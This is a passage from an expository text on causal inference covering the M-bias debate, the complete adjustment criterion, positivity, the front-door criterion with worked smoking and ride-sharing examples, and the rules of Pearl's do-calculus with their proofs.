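Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, derive exact formulas for linear models with all variables scaled to have variance 1. Let a and b be the correlations of U₁ with X and C, and let c and d be the correlations of U₂ with C and Y. If X has no effect on Y, adjusting for C gives an apparent effect of

$$-\frac{abcd}{1 - (ab)^2}$$

The bias is −0.0016 when all four correlations are 0.2 and −0.0082 when all four are 0.3. It is small because it is a product of four correlations, each below 1.

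Simulations in *Implications of M bias in epidemiologic studies* (Liu, Brookhart and colleagues, 2012) support the same conclusion. In the realistic scenarios among the 178 simulated with a binary treatment, the bias ranged from −2% to −5%. It exceeded 15% only when the collider depended very strongly on the unmeasured factors, with relative risks of 8 or more.

Leaving out a real confounder usually causes more bias than adjusting for the collider in an M-graph. Ding and Miratrix also consider a "butterfly" graph, where C is the M's collider but also causes both X and Y. With all correlations at 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. They doubt that exact M-graphs are common, since the two hidden causes must be independent. In the seat-belt example, income and family background probably shape both attitudes, and an attitude to health probably affects smoking directly.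 They conclude that in linear systems, adjusting for all pre-treatment covariates is reasonable except in extreme cases.

Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepts Ding and Miratrix's algebra but not their conclusion. He compares M-bias with the bias that adjustment is meant to remove, which arises when U₁ and U₂ are correlated. If all the correlations are equal, the formula gives an M-bias of 20% to 30% of that bias for correlations between 0.2 and 0.3, and 69% to 92% for correlations between 0.6 and 0.7. (Pearl's figures for the stronger correlations, 94% to 137%, do not follow from the formula.) He also points out that the signs of the correlations matter. When every correlation is 0.2, including the one between U₁ and U₂, adjustment reduces the bias by 29%. If the correlation between U₁ and U₂ is −0.2, adjustment increases the bias by 13%. Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly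 Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, examined a wider range of values and confirmed some of Ding and Miratrix's results, but also found cases in which adjusting does as much harm as not adjusting.

Pearl is right that measuring a covariate before treatment does not make it safe to adjust for. But the calculations support much of Rubin's practice, because adjusting for a variable is usually the smaller risk when it may well be a confounder and the correlations are modest. They do not justify adjusting for a variable that affects neither the treatment nor the outcome and matters only as a collider. Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser's "disjunctive cause criterion" is a useful compromise, under which researchers adjust for every pre-treatment covariate that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. It requires less knowledge than a full graph, and it excludes C in the M-graph.

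The dispute was partly about whether graphs are useful at all. Rubin did not find them "helpful to clear thinking about the estimation of causal effects" (quoted in Pearl 2009, a technical report on the exchange). It was also about Bayesian statistics. In *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (2009), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Pearl asks whether Bayesianism requires analysts to condition on all available measurements. Bayesians do use all their data, but that is different from comparing people with equal values of C. A Bayesian who believed the M-graph would model C together with U₁ and U₂, and would not report the C-adjusted difference as the effect.

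### The complete criterion

The back-door criterion is sufficient but not necessary for valid adjustment. Shpitser and colleagues give an example in which X is a drug, Y is an outcome measured soon afterwards and Z is long-term alcohol abuse. If the drinking came first, it affects both the response to the drug and the outcome, so an investigator should adjust for it. If it came after the drug, it had no time to affect the outcome, and the graph is Z ← X → Y. Z is then a descendant of X and fails condition 1, but adjusting for it does no harm because Z is independent of Y given X. An investigator who doesn't know which came first can therefore safely adjust for Z.

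Shpitser and colleagues replace the two conditions with weaker ones. Call a path from X to Y causal if all its arrows point towards Y. For a single treatment X, adjusting for Z is valid if and only if

1. Z contains no variable that lies on a causal path from X to Y (other than X itself), and no descendant of such a variable, and
2. Z blocks every non-causal path from X to Y.

This adjustment criterion is complete, which means that if Z fails it, the adjustment formula is wrong for some model with the same graph. Condition 2 now has to cover paths that start with an arrow out of X, such as X → S ← V → Y. Adjusting for S alone opens this path, but adjusting for S and V together is valid. Shpitser later revised the criterion, and Perković and colleagues published proofs for the revised version and extended it to graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown.

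The weaker conditions admit more sets but do not make adjustment possible for any additional effects, because removing all descendants of X from any valid set leaves a set that satisfies the back-door criterion. To find out whether a valid set exists, it is enough to test the set of all recorded ancestors of X or Y, excluding X, Y and everything that condition 1 forbids. Perković and colleagues show that if this set fails, every other set fails too. Their software, dagitty, carries out the search.

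When the search for an adjustment set fails, another method may still identify the effect. In one of Gorbach and colleagues' examples, the graph contains the back-door path X ← C₂ ← C₁ ↔ Y, which can be blocked only by conditioning on C₁ or C₂. The graph also contains the bidirected edge X ↔ C₁, so conditioning on C₁ or its descendant C₂ opens the path X ↔ C₁ ↔ Y. No adjustment set therefore works, but a more complicated formula recovers the effect.

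All of this assumes that researchers agree on the graph, and often they don't. Some social scientists respond by running a regression with every combination of plausible controls and reporting the spread of the estimates. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo 2026) describes a 2025 dispute about this practice. Katrin Auspurg argued for a few well-justified models that include the confounders and exclude post-treatment variables. In one application, only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed her rules. Her opponents replied that researchers disagree about what counts as justified. Okubo proposes writing down several candidate graphs and, for each one, keeping only the regressions that satisfy the complete criterion.

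Estimates of a job-training programme's effect on earnings ran from about −$8,500 to +$1,700 across all combinations of controls. The changes of sign came from regressions that left out participants' earlier earnings. Controls chosen using graphs that treat earlier earnings as a confounder gave an estimate of about +$1,000. In a study of how union membership affects wages, it was unclear whether occupation is a confounder or a mediator. One in five of all the regressions gave a negative effect, but controls chosen using each of six candidate graphs gave a positive and statistically significant one. Under a seventh graph, in which occupation is a confounder before a worker joins the union and a mediator afterwards, no set of controls in the data is valid.

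### When positivity fails

The adjustment formula uses P(y | x, z) for every group z in the population, but this probability is undefined for any group where nobody received treatment x.

If every carrier of the genotype smoked, an investigator who had recorded smoking, genotype and cancer but not tar could not determine P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) exactly. The calculation gives half the weight to carriers who don't smoke, and there would be none to observe. Their probability of cancer could be anything from 0 to 1, so the investigator could conclude only that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) lies between 0.065 and 0.565. The investigator could restrict the question to non-carriers, for whom smoking raises the probability of cancer from 0.13 to 0.37. Another option would be to assume that smoking adds the same amount of risk for carriers, which is true in this model, but the investigator could not confirm it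 from the data.

Estimates are also unreliable when a group contains very few treated or untreated people. If 99% of carriers smoked, a sample of 1,000 people would contain about five non-smoking carriers, and those five would determine half of the estimate for do(X = 0). Adjusting for more variables makes this worse because it divides people into smaller groups; twenty yes-or-no covariates define more than a million. Rubin (2008) therefore advises researchers to check the overlap between treated and untreated people before looking at any outcomes, and to reject a data set if the overlap is too poor.

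A graph can sometimes let an investigator calculate a probability for a group that is missing from the data. If the investigator in the smoking example had also recorded tar, they could have found that 10% of non-smokers without the genotype have tar in their lungs, and by the graph this share is the same for non-smoking carriers. They could also have found how often carriers who smoke get cancer with tar (0.8) and without it (0.5). The correct probability of cancer for non-smoking carriers, the missing group, is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53.

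## The front-door criterion: using a mediator when the confounder is hidden

Suppose nobody has recorded the genotype in the smoking example, so that no adjustment can block the back-door path X ← U → Y. In the 1995 paper, Pearl showed that a mediator such as tar can still identify the effect. A variable M, or a set of variables, satisfies the **front-door criterion** for the effect of X on Y if

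1. every path along the arrows from X to Y passes through M,
2. no back-door path from X to M is open, and
3. X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The smoking graph meets all three conditions. Smoking affects cancer only through tar. The one back-door path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M, which the collider Y blocks. The one back-door path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, and conditioning on X blocks it. The front-door formula then gives the effect:

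$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m \Big[ \sum_{x'} P(x')\, P(y \mid m, x') \Big]\, P(m \mid x)$$

The formula combines two effects. The factor P(m | x) is the effect of smoking on tar, which needs no adjustment because nothing confounds it. The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer. Smoking and the genotype confound this effect, but adjusting for smoking removes the bias, so the inner sum is just the adjustment formula with X as the covariate. X therefore appears both as x, the value that somebody sets, and as x′, which runs over the values people chose for themselves.

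### The smoking example without the genotype

Among 1,000 people, an investigator who had recorded only smoking, tar and cancer would see this:

| | People | Cancer cases | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 450 | 324 | 0.72 |
| Smokers without tar | 50 | 21 | 0.42 |
| Non-smokers with tar | 50 | 24 | 0.48 |
| Non-smokers without tar | 450 | 81 | 0.18 |

Comparing everyone who has tar with everyone who doesn't gives 0.70 against 0.20. That difference is too large, because most people with tar smoke and most smokers carry the genotype. Among smokers alone, and among non-smokers alone, tar adds 0.3 to the probability of cancer. Half the population smokes, so the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.60 with tar and 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.30 without it, or 0.3 + 0.3M for short. The outer sum weights these by how often smokers and non-smokers have tar:

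$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = 0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.57$$
$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}0)) = 0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.33$$

These are the answers that graph surgery gave with full knowledge of the genotype.

The front-door formula gives the right answer no matter how strongly the genotype affects cancer. Adjusting for tar in a single step gave the same figures only by coincidence.

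When the relationships are linear, two regressions give the front-door estimate. Regressing tar on smoking gives a coefficient of 0.8, and regressing cancer on tar and smoking gives a coefficient of 0.3 on tar. Their product, 0.24, is the estimated effect of smoking on cancer. The second regression also gives a coefficient of 0.24 on smoking, which in this model comes entirely from the genotype and not from a direct effect of smoking.

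### Why the formula works

The truncated factorisation gives the effect in terms of the hidden genotype:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_u P(y \mid m, u)\, P(u)$$

Two independences in the graph make it possible to remove u. Once we know whether somebody smokes, their tar tells us nothing more about their genotype, so P(u | x′) = P(u | x′, m). And once we know their tar and genotype, their smoking tells us nothing more about cancer, so P(y | m, u) = P(y | x′, m, u). Therefore

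$$\sum_u P(y \mid m, u)\, P(u) = \sum_{x'} P(x') \sum_u P(y \mid x', m, u)\, P(u \mid x', m) = \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', m)\, P(x')$$

which is the inner sum of the front-door formula. (The do-calculus reaches the same result by manipulating symbols, without writing out the sum over u.)

Even when hidden causes confound X and Y, an investigator can sometimes identify the effect of X on Y by measuring a suitable mediator between them. Data on X and Y alone could not determine this effect, and the investigator doesn't need to know what the hidden causes are or how many there are. The result goes against a standard warning in statistics, which Pearl traces to a 1958 book by David Cox, not to adjust for anything the treatment affects. The warning is sound for one-step adjustment, but the front-door formula uses the mediator in two separate stages.

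The mediator must also vary for reasons other than the treatment. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, two rows of the table would be empty and nobody could separate the effect of tar from the effect of the genotype. Gupta, Lipton and Childers (2020), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Observed Confounders and Mediators*, analyze how this variation affects precision in linear models with normally distributed errors. The mediator's effect on the outcome is hard to estimate if the mediator follows the treatment too closely, and the treatment's effect on the mediator is hard to estimate if the mediator is too noisy, so precision is highest somewhere in between.

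Gupta and colleagues also consider data that include both the confounder and the mediator, which allow either back-door or front-door adjustment. Either method can be more precise than the other by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the model. Back-door adjustment does badly when the confounder almost determines who gets the treatment. An estimator that uses both variables does better than either method alone.

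### When the conditions fail

The smoking story is a poor example of the front-door criterion. The statistician David Freedman objected that smoking might cause cancer by routes other than tar, that the genotype might also affect tar, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens (2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar and cancer. All of these problems can bias the result, and the running example shows how much bias two of them could cause.

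Suppose first that smoking also affects cancer directly, adding 0.1 to its probability on top of the effect through tar, so that the probability becomes 0.1 + 0.1X + 0.3M + 0.4U. The true effect of smoking is now 0.34, since P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.67 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0.33. The front-door formula gives 0.62 and 0.38, a difference of 0.24, which omits the entire direct effect of 0.1.

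An investigator could not detect this mistake from the data. Exactly the same distribution of smoking, tar and cancer would arise from a model with no direct effect, a baseline cancer probability of 0.067 and a genotype that adds 0.567 to that probability. In that model, 0.24 is the right answer. The investigator therefore needs a reason from outside the data to believe that smoking causes cancer only through tar.

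Now suppose instead that there is no direct effect but half the population works in a hazardous place, whether or not they smoke. Let the workplace raise the probability of tar from 0.8 to 1 for smokers and from 0 to 0.2 for non-smokers, and let it add 0.2 to the probability of cancer. If the baseline probability of cancer is lowered from 0.1 to 0, the overall averages are the same as before and the true effect of smoking is still 0.24. The front-door formula gives 0.33, because people with tar are now more likely to work in a hazardous place, and adjusting for smoking doesn't correct for that. An investigator who had recorded people's workplaces could apply the formula within each type of workplace and average the results.

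### Are there convincing applications?

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie suggest that the front-door method might one day become a serious competitor to randomised trials. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth were more sceptical in their comment on the 1995 paper. They thought that situations where one could confidently assume the hidden confounder has no direct effect on the mediator "seem likely to be exceptional". In 2020, Imbens knew of no application in economics that explicitly used the method.

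Imbens compares the front-door criterion with instrumental variables, a method economists use widely. An instrument influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it, so both methods assume that one variable affects the outcome only through another. But an experimenter can randomise an instrument, which guarantees that nothing confounds it. Imbens argues that no design can guarantee the same for a mediator and the outcome.

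Pearl replies that he does not dispute Freedman's criticism of the smoking example and would defer to cancer specialists on whether the diagram is accurate. Imbens finds this unsatisfactory. He says that if none of the writers who use this favourite example will defend its assumptions, it is hard to believe that there are many credible examples to be found. This is a fair complaint about the method's usefulness, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which establishes only what follows if the conditions hold.

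The political scientists Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, tried the method on a case where a randomised experiment provides a benchmark. The National JTPA Study evaluated a job-training programme in the United States. Signing up is the treatment, showing up for training is the mediator and 18-month earnings are the outcome. Nobody could get the training without signing up, so the data contain no one with M = 1 and X = 0. In that situation the formula gives the effect only for people who signed up, and it simplifies to

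$$P(M{=}1 \mid X{=}1) \times \big( E[Y \mid X{=}1, M{=}1] - E[Y \mid X{=}1, M{=}0] \big)$$

where E stands for the average. This is the share of people who showed up, multiplied by the difference in average earnings between those who showed up and those who didn't. People who never signed up are not needed at all, because the no-shows take their place in the comparison.

Among adult men, 42.7% of those who signed up and were accepted did not enrol. The front-door estimate was $1,375, which is within the experiment's 95% confidence interval but somewhat above its central estimate. Glynn and Kashin had expected an overestimate because people who enrol are probably more diligent than people who don't, and diligence also raises earnings, which violates condition 3. They corrected for this using the earnings gap between the two groups at the start of the programme, which lowered the estimate to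 $1,345, a little closer to the benchmark. Such a small correction implies that the gap was only about $50, so the no-shows were a better comparison group than one might have feared.

The front-door estimates for married men were also closer to the benchmark than those from ordinary regressions comparing participants with eligible people who had not taken part. This was true for every set of covariates Glynn and Kashin tried, including age, race, site and earlier earnings.

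The method did much worse in Glynn and Kashin's other application, estimating the effect of early in-person voting on turnout in Florida in 2008. They took people who had voted early in 2006 and compared the turnout of the whole group with that of the members who did not vote early again. Everyone who voted early in 2008 had voted, but many of them would have voted on election day if they could not vote early, so the estimates were implausibly large. After they subtracted the corresponding estimates for people who had voted absentee or on election day in 2006, a small positive effect remained.

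Glynn and Kashin (2018), in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, argue that front-door adjustment can be a useful alternative to ordinary adjustment even when its assumptions fail, and they derive formulas for comparing the two biases. They do not present job training as a case where the assumptions hold. The benchmark supports their argument for job training, but the Florida estimates show that the bias can also be very large.

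Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, wanted an application in which the conditions do hold. They used 95.6 million Uber and Lyft rides taken in Chicago in 2019 to ask whether agreeing to share a ride makes passengers less likely to tip. A passenger who agrees to share gets a lower fare, but the app finds a second passenger only about 70% of the time. Agreeing to share is the treatment, and actually sharing is the mediator. The hidden confounder is frugality, since frugal passengers choose the cheaper service and tip less.

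| | Share of rides with a tip |
|---|---|
| Did not authorise sharing | 20.4% |
| Authorised sharing but rode alone | 9.2% |
| Authorised sharing and shared | 8.6% |

In the raw data, passengers who authorised sharing tipped rarely whether or not anyone joined them, which suggests that sharing itself has little effect on tipping. Bellemare and colleagues controlled for the fare and compared rides between the same two areas of the city in the same two-hour period of the same day, because something like a crowd leaving a baseball game could affect both the chance of a match and the quality of the trip. In an ordinary regression with these controls, authorising sharing lowers the probability of a tip by 6.3 percentage points. In the front-door analysis, authorising sharing raises the probability of actually sharing by 0.677, and actually sharing lowers the probability of a tip by 1.15 percentage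 points. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 0.8 points. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to the kind of passenger who authorises sharing. As in the job-training study, the estimate applies only to people who took the treatment.

Conditions 2 and 3 are much more believable here than in the smoking example, because an algorithm decides who shares, based on time, demand and driver supply. If the company matched passengers by lottery, both conditions would hold by design. Imbens's claim that no design can guarantee them is therefore too strong. Condition 1 would still be an assumption, as it is for a randomised instrument.

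Condition 1 is also the study's weak point. Passengers who have chosen the budget option might feel less obliged to tip even when they ride alone. The front-door estimate would miss this direct effect of authorising sharing, as it missed the direct effect of smoking. The fare is another problem. Bellemare and colleagues treat it as a cause of the choice because passengers see both prices before choosing, but the fare a passenger pays depends on the choice, and people often tip a percentage of the fare. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge the problem, expect the bias to be small, and report that leaving out the fare does not change the overall conclusion. But an estimate that holds the fare fixed excludes any effect of the lower price on tipping. The study makes a good case that the inconvenience of sharing has little effect on tips, but a weaker case that choosing the cheaper service has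 little effect.

Bellemare and colleagues suggest looking for other settings where chance or an algorithm intervenes between a choice and its outcome. Some of their suggestions involve tests that make mistakes, such as a background check that may miss a criminal record or report one that doesn't exist. Because the errors go in both directions, all four combinations of criminal record and check result occur, and the formula would give the effect of a record on employment for the whole population. Condition 1 needs a defence here too, since a long gap in someone's work history could put off an employer without any background check.

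Economists use a close relative of the method to predict long-term effects from short-term results. They estimate how a treatment changes early outcomes using one data set, usually from an experiment, and estimate how those outcomes relate to the final one using another. They then combine the two estimates. As with the front-door criterion, this works only if the treatment affects the final outcome entirely through the early ones and no hidden factor influences both the early and final outcomes.

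A front-door structure can be part of a larger problem. Gorbach and colleagues construct an example in which the variables that confound the treatment and the mediator themselves form a second front-door structure. The effect is still identifiable, through a formula with five component functions that software derives from the graph. Deriving the formula by hand from potential outcomes would mean listing every independence it needs, and starting again whenever an assumption changed. Imbens accepts that graphs make such derivations easier, but he considers this secondary to the harder problem of convincing an audience that the arrows missing from the graph are really absent.

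## The three rules of do-calculus

The back-door and front-door criteria each cover one pattern of arrows. The do-calculus, which Pearl published in the same 1995 paper, works on any acyclic graph. Each of its three rules lets an investigator rewrite an expression containing do(·) when the graph meets a certain condition. If a series of rewritings removes every do, the resulting formula uses only observational data.

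A derivation uses ordinary probability between applications of the rules. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) list the permitted steps in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*: summing over a variable, splitting a joint probability with the chain rule, dividing to get a conditional probability, and subtracting from 1.

### Notation

The rules apply to four non-overlapping sets of variables, X, Y, Z and W. Y is the outcome, X contains the variables already set by intervention, Z contains the variables that the rule deals with, and W contains any other observed variables. X and W may be empty. These letters are placeholders, so a variable named X in a graph may belong to Z in a rule.

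The expression P(y | do(x), z, w) is the probability that Y = y among the cases with Z = z and W = w in the population after an intervention sets X to x. In the smoking example, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1), M = 1) is the cancer rate among people with tar in a population where everybody has to smoke.

The conditions refer to altered copies of the graph G:

- $G_{\overline{X}}$ is G without the arrows into X.
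- $G_{\underline{X}}$ is G without the arrows out of X.
- $G_{\overline{X}\underline{Z}}$ is G without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z.

Andrew Heiss's online tutorial *do-calculus* suggests thinking of each line as a wall. A wall above X blocks incoming arrows, and a wall below X blocks outgoing ones. A bidirected edge has an arrowhead at each end, so a line above X removes it and a line below X leaves it in place. $G_{\overline{X}}$ is the graph that surgery produces. $G_{\underline{X}}$ is useful because the only paths it leaves between X and other variables are back-door paths, though it does not represent any intervention.

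### Rule 1: adding or removing an observation

$$P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w)$$

This holds if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in $G_{\overline{X}}$, the graph with all arrows into X removed. So d-separation still implies conditional independence after an intervention, provided one applies it to this modified graph.

Suppose half the population in the smoking example lives under a cigarette tax, Z, which discourages smoking and is unrelated to genotype. With the tax, 70% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers smoke. Without it, 90% of carriers and 30% of non-carriers do. Among smokers, the cancer rate is 72% with the tax and 67% without it, because people who smoke despite the tax are more likely to carry the genotype. In the graph, conditioning on the collider X opens the path Z → X ← U → Y.

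If somebody makes everybody smoke, both arrows into smoking (X) disappear and no path connects the tax (Z) to cancer (Y). Rule 1 then applies, and the cancer rate is 57% with or without the tax. The rule would not apply if the tax also paid for cancer prevention, because removing the arrows into X would leave the arrow Z → Y in place.

### Rule 2: exchanging an action for an observation

$$P(y \mid do(x), w, do(z)) = P(y \mid do(x), w, z)$$

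Here X and W must d-separate Y from Z in $G_{\overline{X}\underline{Z}}$. Removing the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths between Z and Y. If X and W block these paths, any remaining dependence between Z and Y in the full graph comes from the effects of Z, so seeing Z = z and setting Z to z lead to the same prediction.

Removing the arrow out of smoking turns the smoking graph into X ← U → Y ← M. The collider Y blocks the path between smoking and tar, so P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). But the path X ← U → Y is open, so the rule does not allow us to replace P(y | do(x)) with P(y | x), which are 0.57 and 0.69 for smokers. If the investigator has recorded the genotype U, conditioning on it closes the path, and P(y | do(x), u) = P(y | x, u).

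### Rule 3: adding or removing an action

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), w)$$

The condition is again that X and W d-separate Y from Z, this time in $G_{\overline{X}\,\overline{Z(W)}}$, which is G without the arrows into X or into Z(W). The set Z(W) contains only those members of Z that are not ancestors of any variable in W in the graph $G_{\overline{X}}$. (A variable's ancestors are all the variables from which one can reach it by following the arrows.)

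When W is empty, Z(W) is all of Z, and the condition is that Z has no effect on Y once we set X. For example, P(x | do(m)) = P(x), since clearing the tar from everybody's lungs would not change who smokes. Similarly, P(y | do(m), do(x)) = P(y | do(m)), because smoking affects cancer only through tar. If smoking also caused cancer directly, the arrow X → Y would remain after the surgery and the rule would not apply. With the direct effect of 0.1 from the earlier example, the cancer rate with tar in everybody's lungs would be 0.7 if everybody smoked and 0.6 if nobody did.

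The restriction on which arrows to remove matters when W contains an effect of Z. Suppose we want to delete do(x) from P(y | do(x), m), the cancer rate for people with a given amount of tar after an intervention on smoking. Removing the arrow into X would leave X → M → Y ← U, where M blocks the only path between smoking and cancer, so the rule would wrongly give P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | m). In the undisturbed population, 70% of people with tar get cancer, but the figure is 60% whether everybody is made to smoke or nobody is allowed to.

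The reason is that tar is normally a sign of smoking, and therefore of the genotype, which 74% of people with tar carry. When somebody else decides who smokes, tar no longer indicates the genotype, and only 50% of people with tar carry it. Rule 3 avoids the mistake because smoking is an ancestor of tar and keeps its incoming arrow. This leaves the path X ← U → Y open, so the rule does not apply.

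If Z contains several variables, those that are ancestors of W keep their incoming arrows and the others lose them. The test for ancestors uses $G_{\overline{X}}$ because a variable that influences W only through X stops influencing it once an intervention sets X. The cigarette tax, for instance, is an ancestor of tar in the original graph but not after an intervention on smoking.

Heiss's tutorial also gives a simplified rule 3 that leaves out the restriction. It is meant for graphs with a single confounder, and it is safe as long as the intervention does not affect the variables being conditioned on. If applied to tar, it would give 70%, which is wrong.

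### Why the rules are sound

Rule 1 follows from the theorem that d-separation is valid in every acyclic model with independent errors. Replacing the equation for X with a constant leaves the model acyclic and the remaining errors independent, so the theorem also applies to the modified model. Hidden common causes do not affect the argument, because we can include them in the graph as unobserved variables.

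Rules 2 and 3 compare a population in which somebody sets Z with one in which nobody does. Pearl's proof represents this difference by adding an intervention variable F_Z with an arrow into Z, as in Dawid's graphs. If Z contains several variables, each gets its own intervention variable. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) uses such variables to restate the rules. After surgery on X,

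- rule 2 holds if Y is independent of F_Z given X, Z and W, because it then makes no difference how Z got its value, and
- rule 3 holds if Y is independent of F_Z given X and W, because it then makes no difference whether anybody intervened on Z at all.

We still need to show that the graphical conditions guarantee these independences. Every path from F_Z to Y starts with F_Z → Z, then continues either forwards along an arrow out of Z or backwards along an arrow into Z.

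For rule 2, we condition on Z. This blocks paths that start F_Z → Z →, where Z is the middle of a chain, and opens paths that start F_Z → Z ←, where Z is a collider. X and W must therefore block every back-door path from Z to Y, which we check in the graph $G_{\overline{X}\underline{Z}}$.

Rule 3 does not condition on Z, so the forward paths are open unless X or W blocks them. The collider at Z blocks the backward paths unless W contains a descendant of Z. Arrows into Z therefore matter only for members of Z that are ancestors of W, and the rule keeps those arrows. Pearl credits this part of the proof to David Galles, who also had to handle the complications that arise when Z has several members.

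*Front-door Reducibility* (2025) adds the converse that if the graph does not meet a rule's condition, the rule's equation fails in at least one model with that graph. The equation may still hold in a particular model by coincidence, but an investigator who knows only the graph cannot rely on it.

Rule 1 is unnecessary. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, point out that removing arrows from a graph preserves every existing d-separation, so a graph that meets the condition for rule 1 also meets the conditions for rules 2 and 3. To drop an observation z, one can use rule 2 to replace it with do(z) and then rule 3 to delete do(z). They also show that these two rules, together with ordinary probability, can derive every effect identifiable from the graph and observational data.

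### Deriving the back-door and front-door formulas

With the rules, the earlier argument for the back-door formula fits into three lines:

$$\begin{aligned} P(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid do(x)) && \text{(ordinary probability)} \\ &= \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z \mid do(x)) && \text{(rule 2)} \\ &= \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z) && \text{(rule 3)} \end{aligned}$$

Rule 2 applies because Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Rule 3 applies because Z contains no descendant of X, so every path from X to Z in $G_{\overline{X}}$ contains a collider. In terms of intervention variables, the back-door condition makes Y independent of F_X given X and Z, and the no-descendant condition makes Z independent of F_X.

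For the front-door formula, take the smoking graph with the genotype unrecorded, and start by summing over tar:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(y \mid do(x), m)\, P(m \mid do(x))$$

Rule 2 replaces P(m | do(x)) with P(m | x), as shown above. The other factor is more difficult. Rule 2 cannot turn its do(x) into an observation, because the path X ← U → Y is open, and rule 3 cannot delete it, because smoking is an ancestor of tar. Pearl's solution is to add an intervention on tar, which then makes it possible to remove the one on smoking:

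1. P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)), by rule 2 in reverse. Without the arrows into X and out of M, only X → M and U → Y remain, and no path joins M to Y.
2. P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), by rule 3. Without the arrows into X and M, nothing connects X to any other variable.
3. $P(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_{x'} P(y \mid do(m), x')\, P(x' \mid do(m))$, by ordinary probability.
4. P(y | do(m), x′) = P(y | m, x′), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of M, the only path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, and X blocks it.
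5. P(x′ | do(m)) = P(x′), by rule 3. Without the arrow into M, the only path from M to X is M → Y ← U → X, and the collider Y blocks it.

Multiplying the result by P(m | x) and summing over m gives the front-door formula.

Steps 1 and 2 explain why the cancer rate among people with tar was 60% whether everybody or nobody smoked. Both rates equal P(Y = 1 | do(M = 1)), which does not depend on x. Steps 3 to 5 repeat the back-door derivation for the effect of tar on cancer, with smoking as the covariate. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020) uses the same graph to show that some equalities between interventions follow from several applications of the rules but not from any single one.

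### Three simpler principles

Rule 3 is much harder to explain in words than the other two. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, trace the difficulty to its form: it equates the results of two different interventions because of an independence that holds under a third. They rewrite the rules in terms of potential outcomes, with conditions that one checks on single-world intervention graphs, which show potential outcomes as variables. The rules then follow from three principles:

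- d-separation implies conditional independence, including after an intervention.
- Setting a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing (the consistency assumption).
- An intervention affects only the descendants of the variables that it sets.

Rule 1 is the principle about conditional independence. Rule 2 adds consistency. Write Y(x, z) for the value Y would take if somebody set both X and Z, and Z(x) for the value Z would take if somebody set only X. Then

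$$\begin{aligned} P(Y(x,z){=}y \mid W(x,z){=}w) &= P(Y(x,z){=}y \mid W(x,z){=}w,\, Z(x){=}z) \\ &= P(Y(x){=}y \mid W(x){=}w,\, Z(x){=}z) \end{aligned}$$

Conditional independence lets us add Z(x) = z to the condition. Consistency then lets us drop the intervention on Z, since it makes no difference to people for whom Z would have been z anyway. The derivation of the adjustment formula from ignorability used the same two steps, so Malinsky and colleagues call rule 2 "generalized conditional ignorability".

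In place of rule 3, Malinsky and colleagues put the principle about descendants:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z)) = P(y \mid do(x))$$

whenever no route along the arrows leads from Z to Y without passing through X. This version has no observations W, so it needs no restriction about ancestors. Malinsky and colleagues prove that nothing is lost, because the original rule 3 follows from the simpler one together with the other principles. To see how, divide Z into the set A of variables that are not ancestors of W and the set B of variables that are, and start from P(y | do(x), w):

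1. Add do(a). The variables in A do not affect W, so W cannot block a route from A to Y. The condition for rule 3 can therefore hold only if A does not affect Y either, and an intervention on A changes nothing relevant.
2. Add the observation B = b. The condition for rule 3 guarantees that Y is independent of B given W after the interventions on X and A.
3. Add do(b). By consistency, this makes no difference to people for whom B would have been b anyway.
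4. Drop the observation of what B would have been. Y was independent of it before the intervention on B, and a further intervention cannot create a dependence.

The result is P(y | do(x), do(z), w), as rule 3 requires. The members of B need separate treatment because they affect W, and the original rule keeps the arrows into them for the same reason.

The simpler version is easier to remember and harder to misapply. It also shows which parts of the calculus depend on assumptions about the error terms. Consistency and the principle about descendants hold in every acyclic structural causal model, whatever the distribution of its error terms. Only the conditional independences require an assumption about those terms, and Shpitser and colleagues show that something weaker than full independence is enough.

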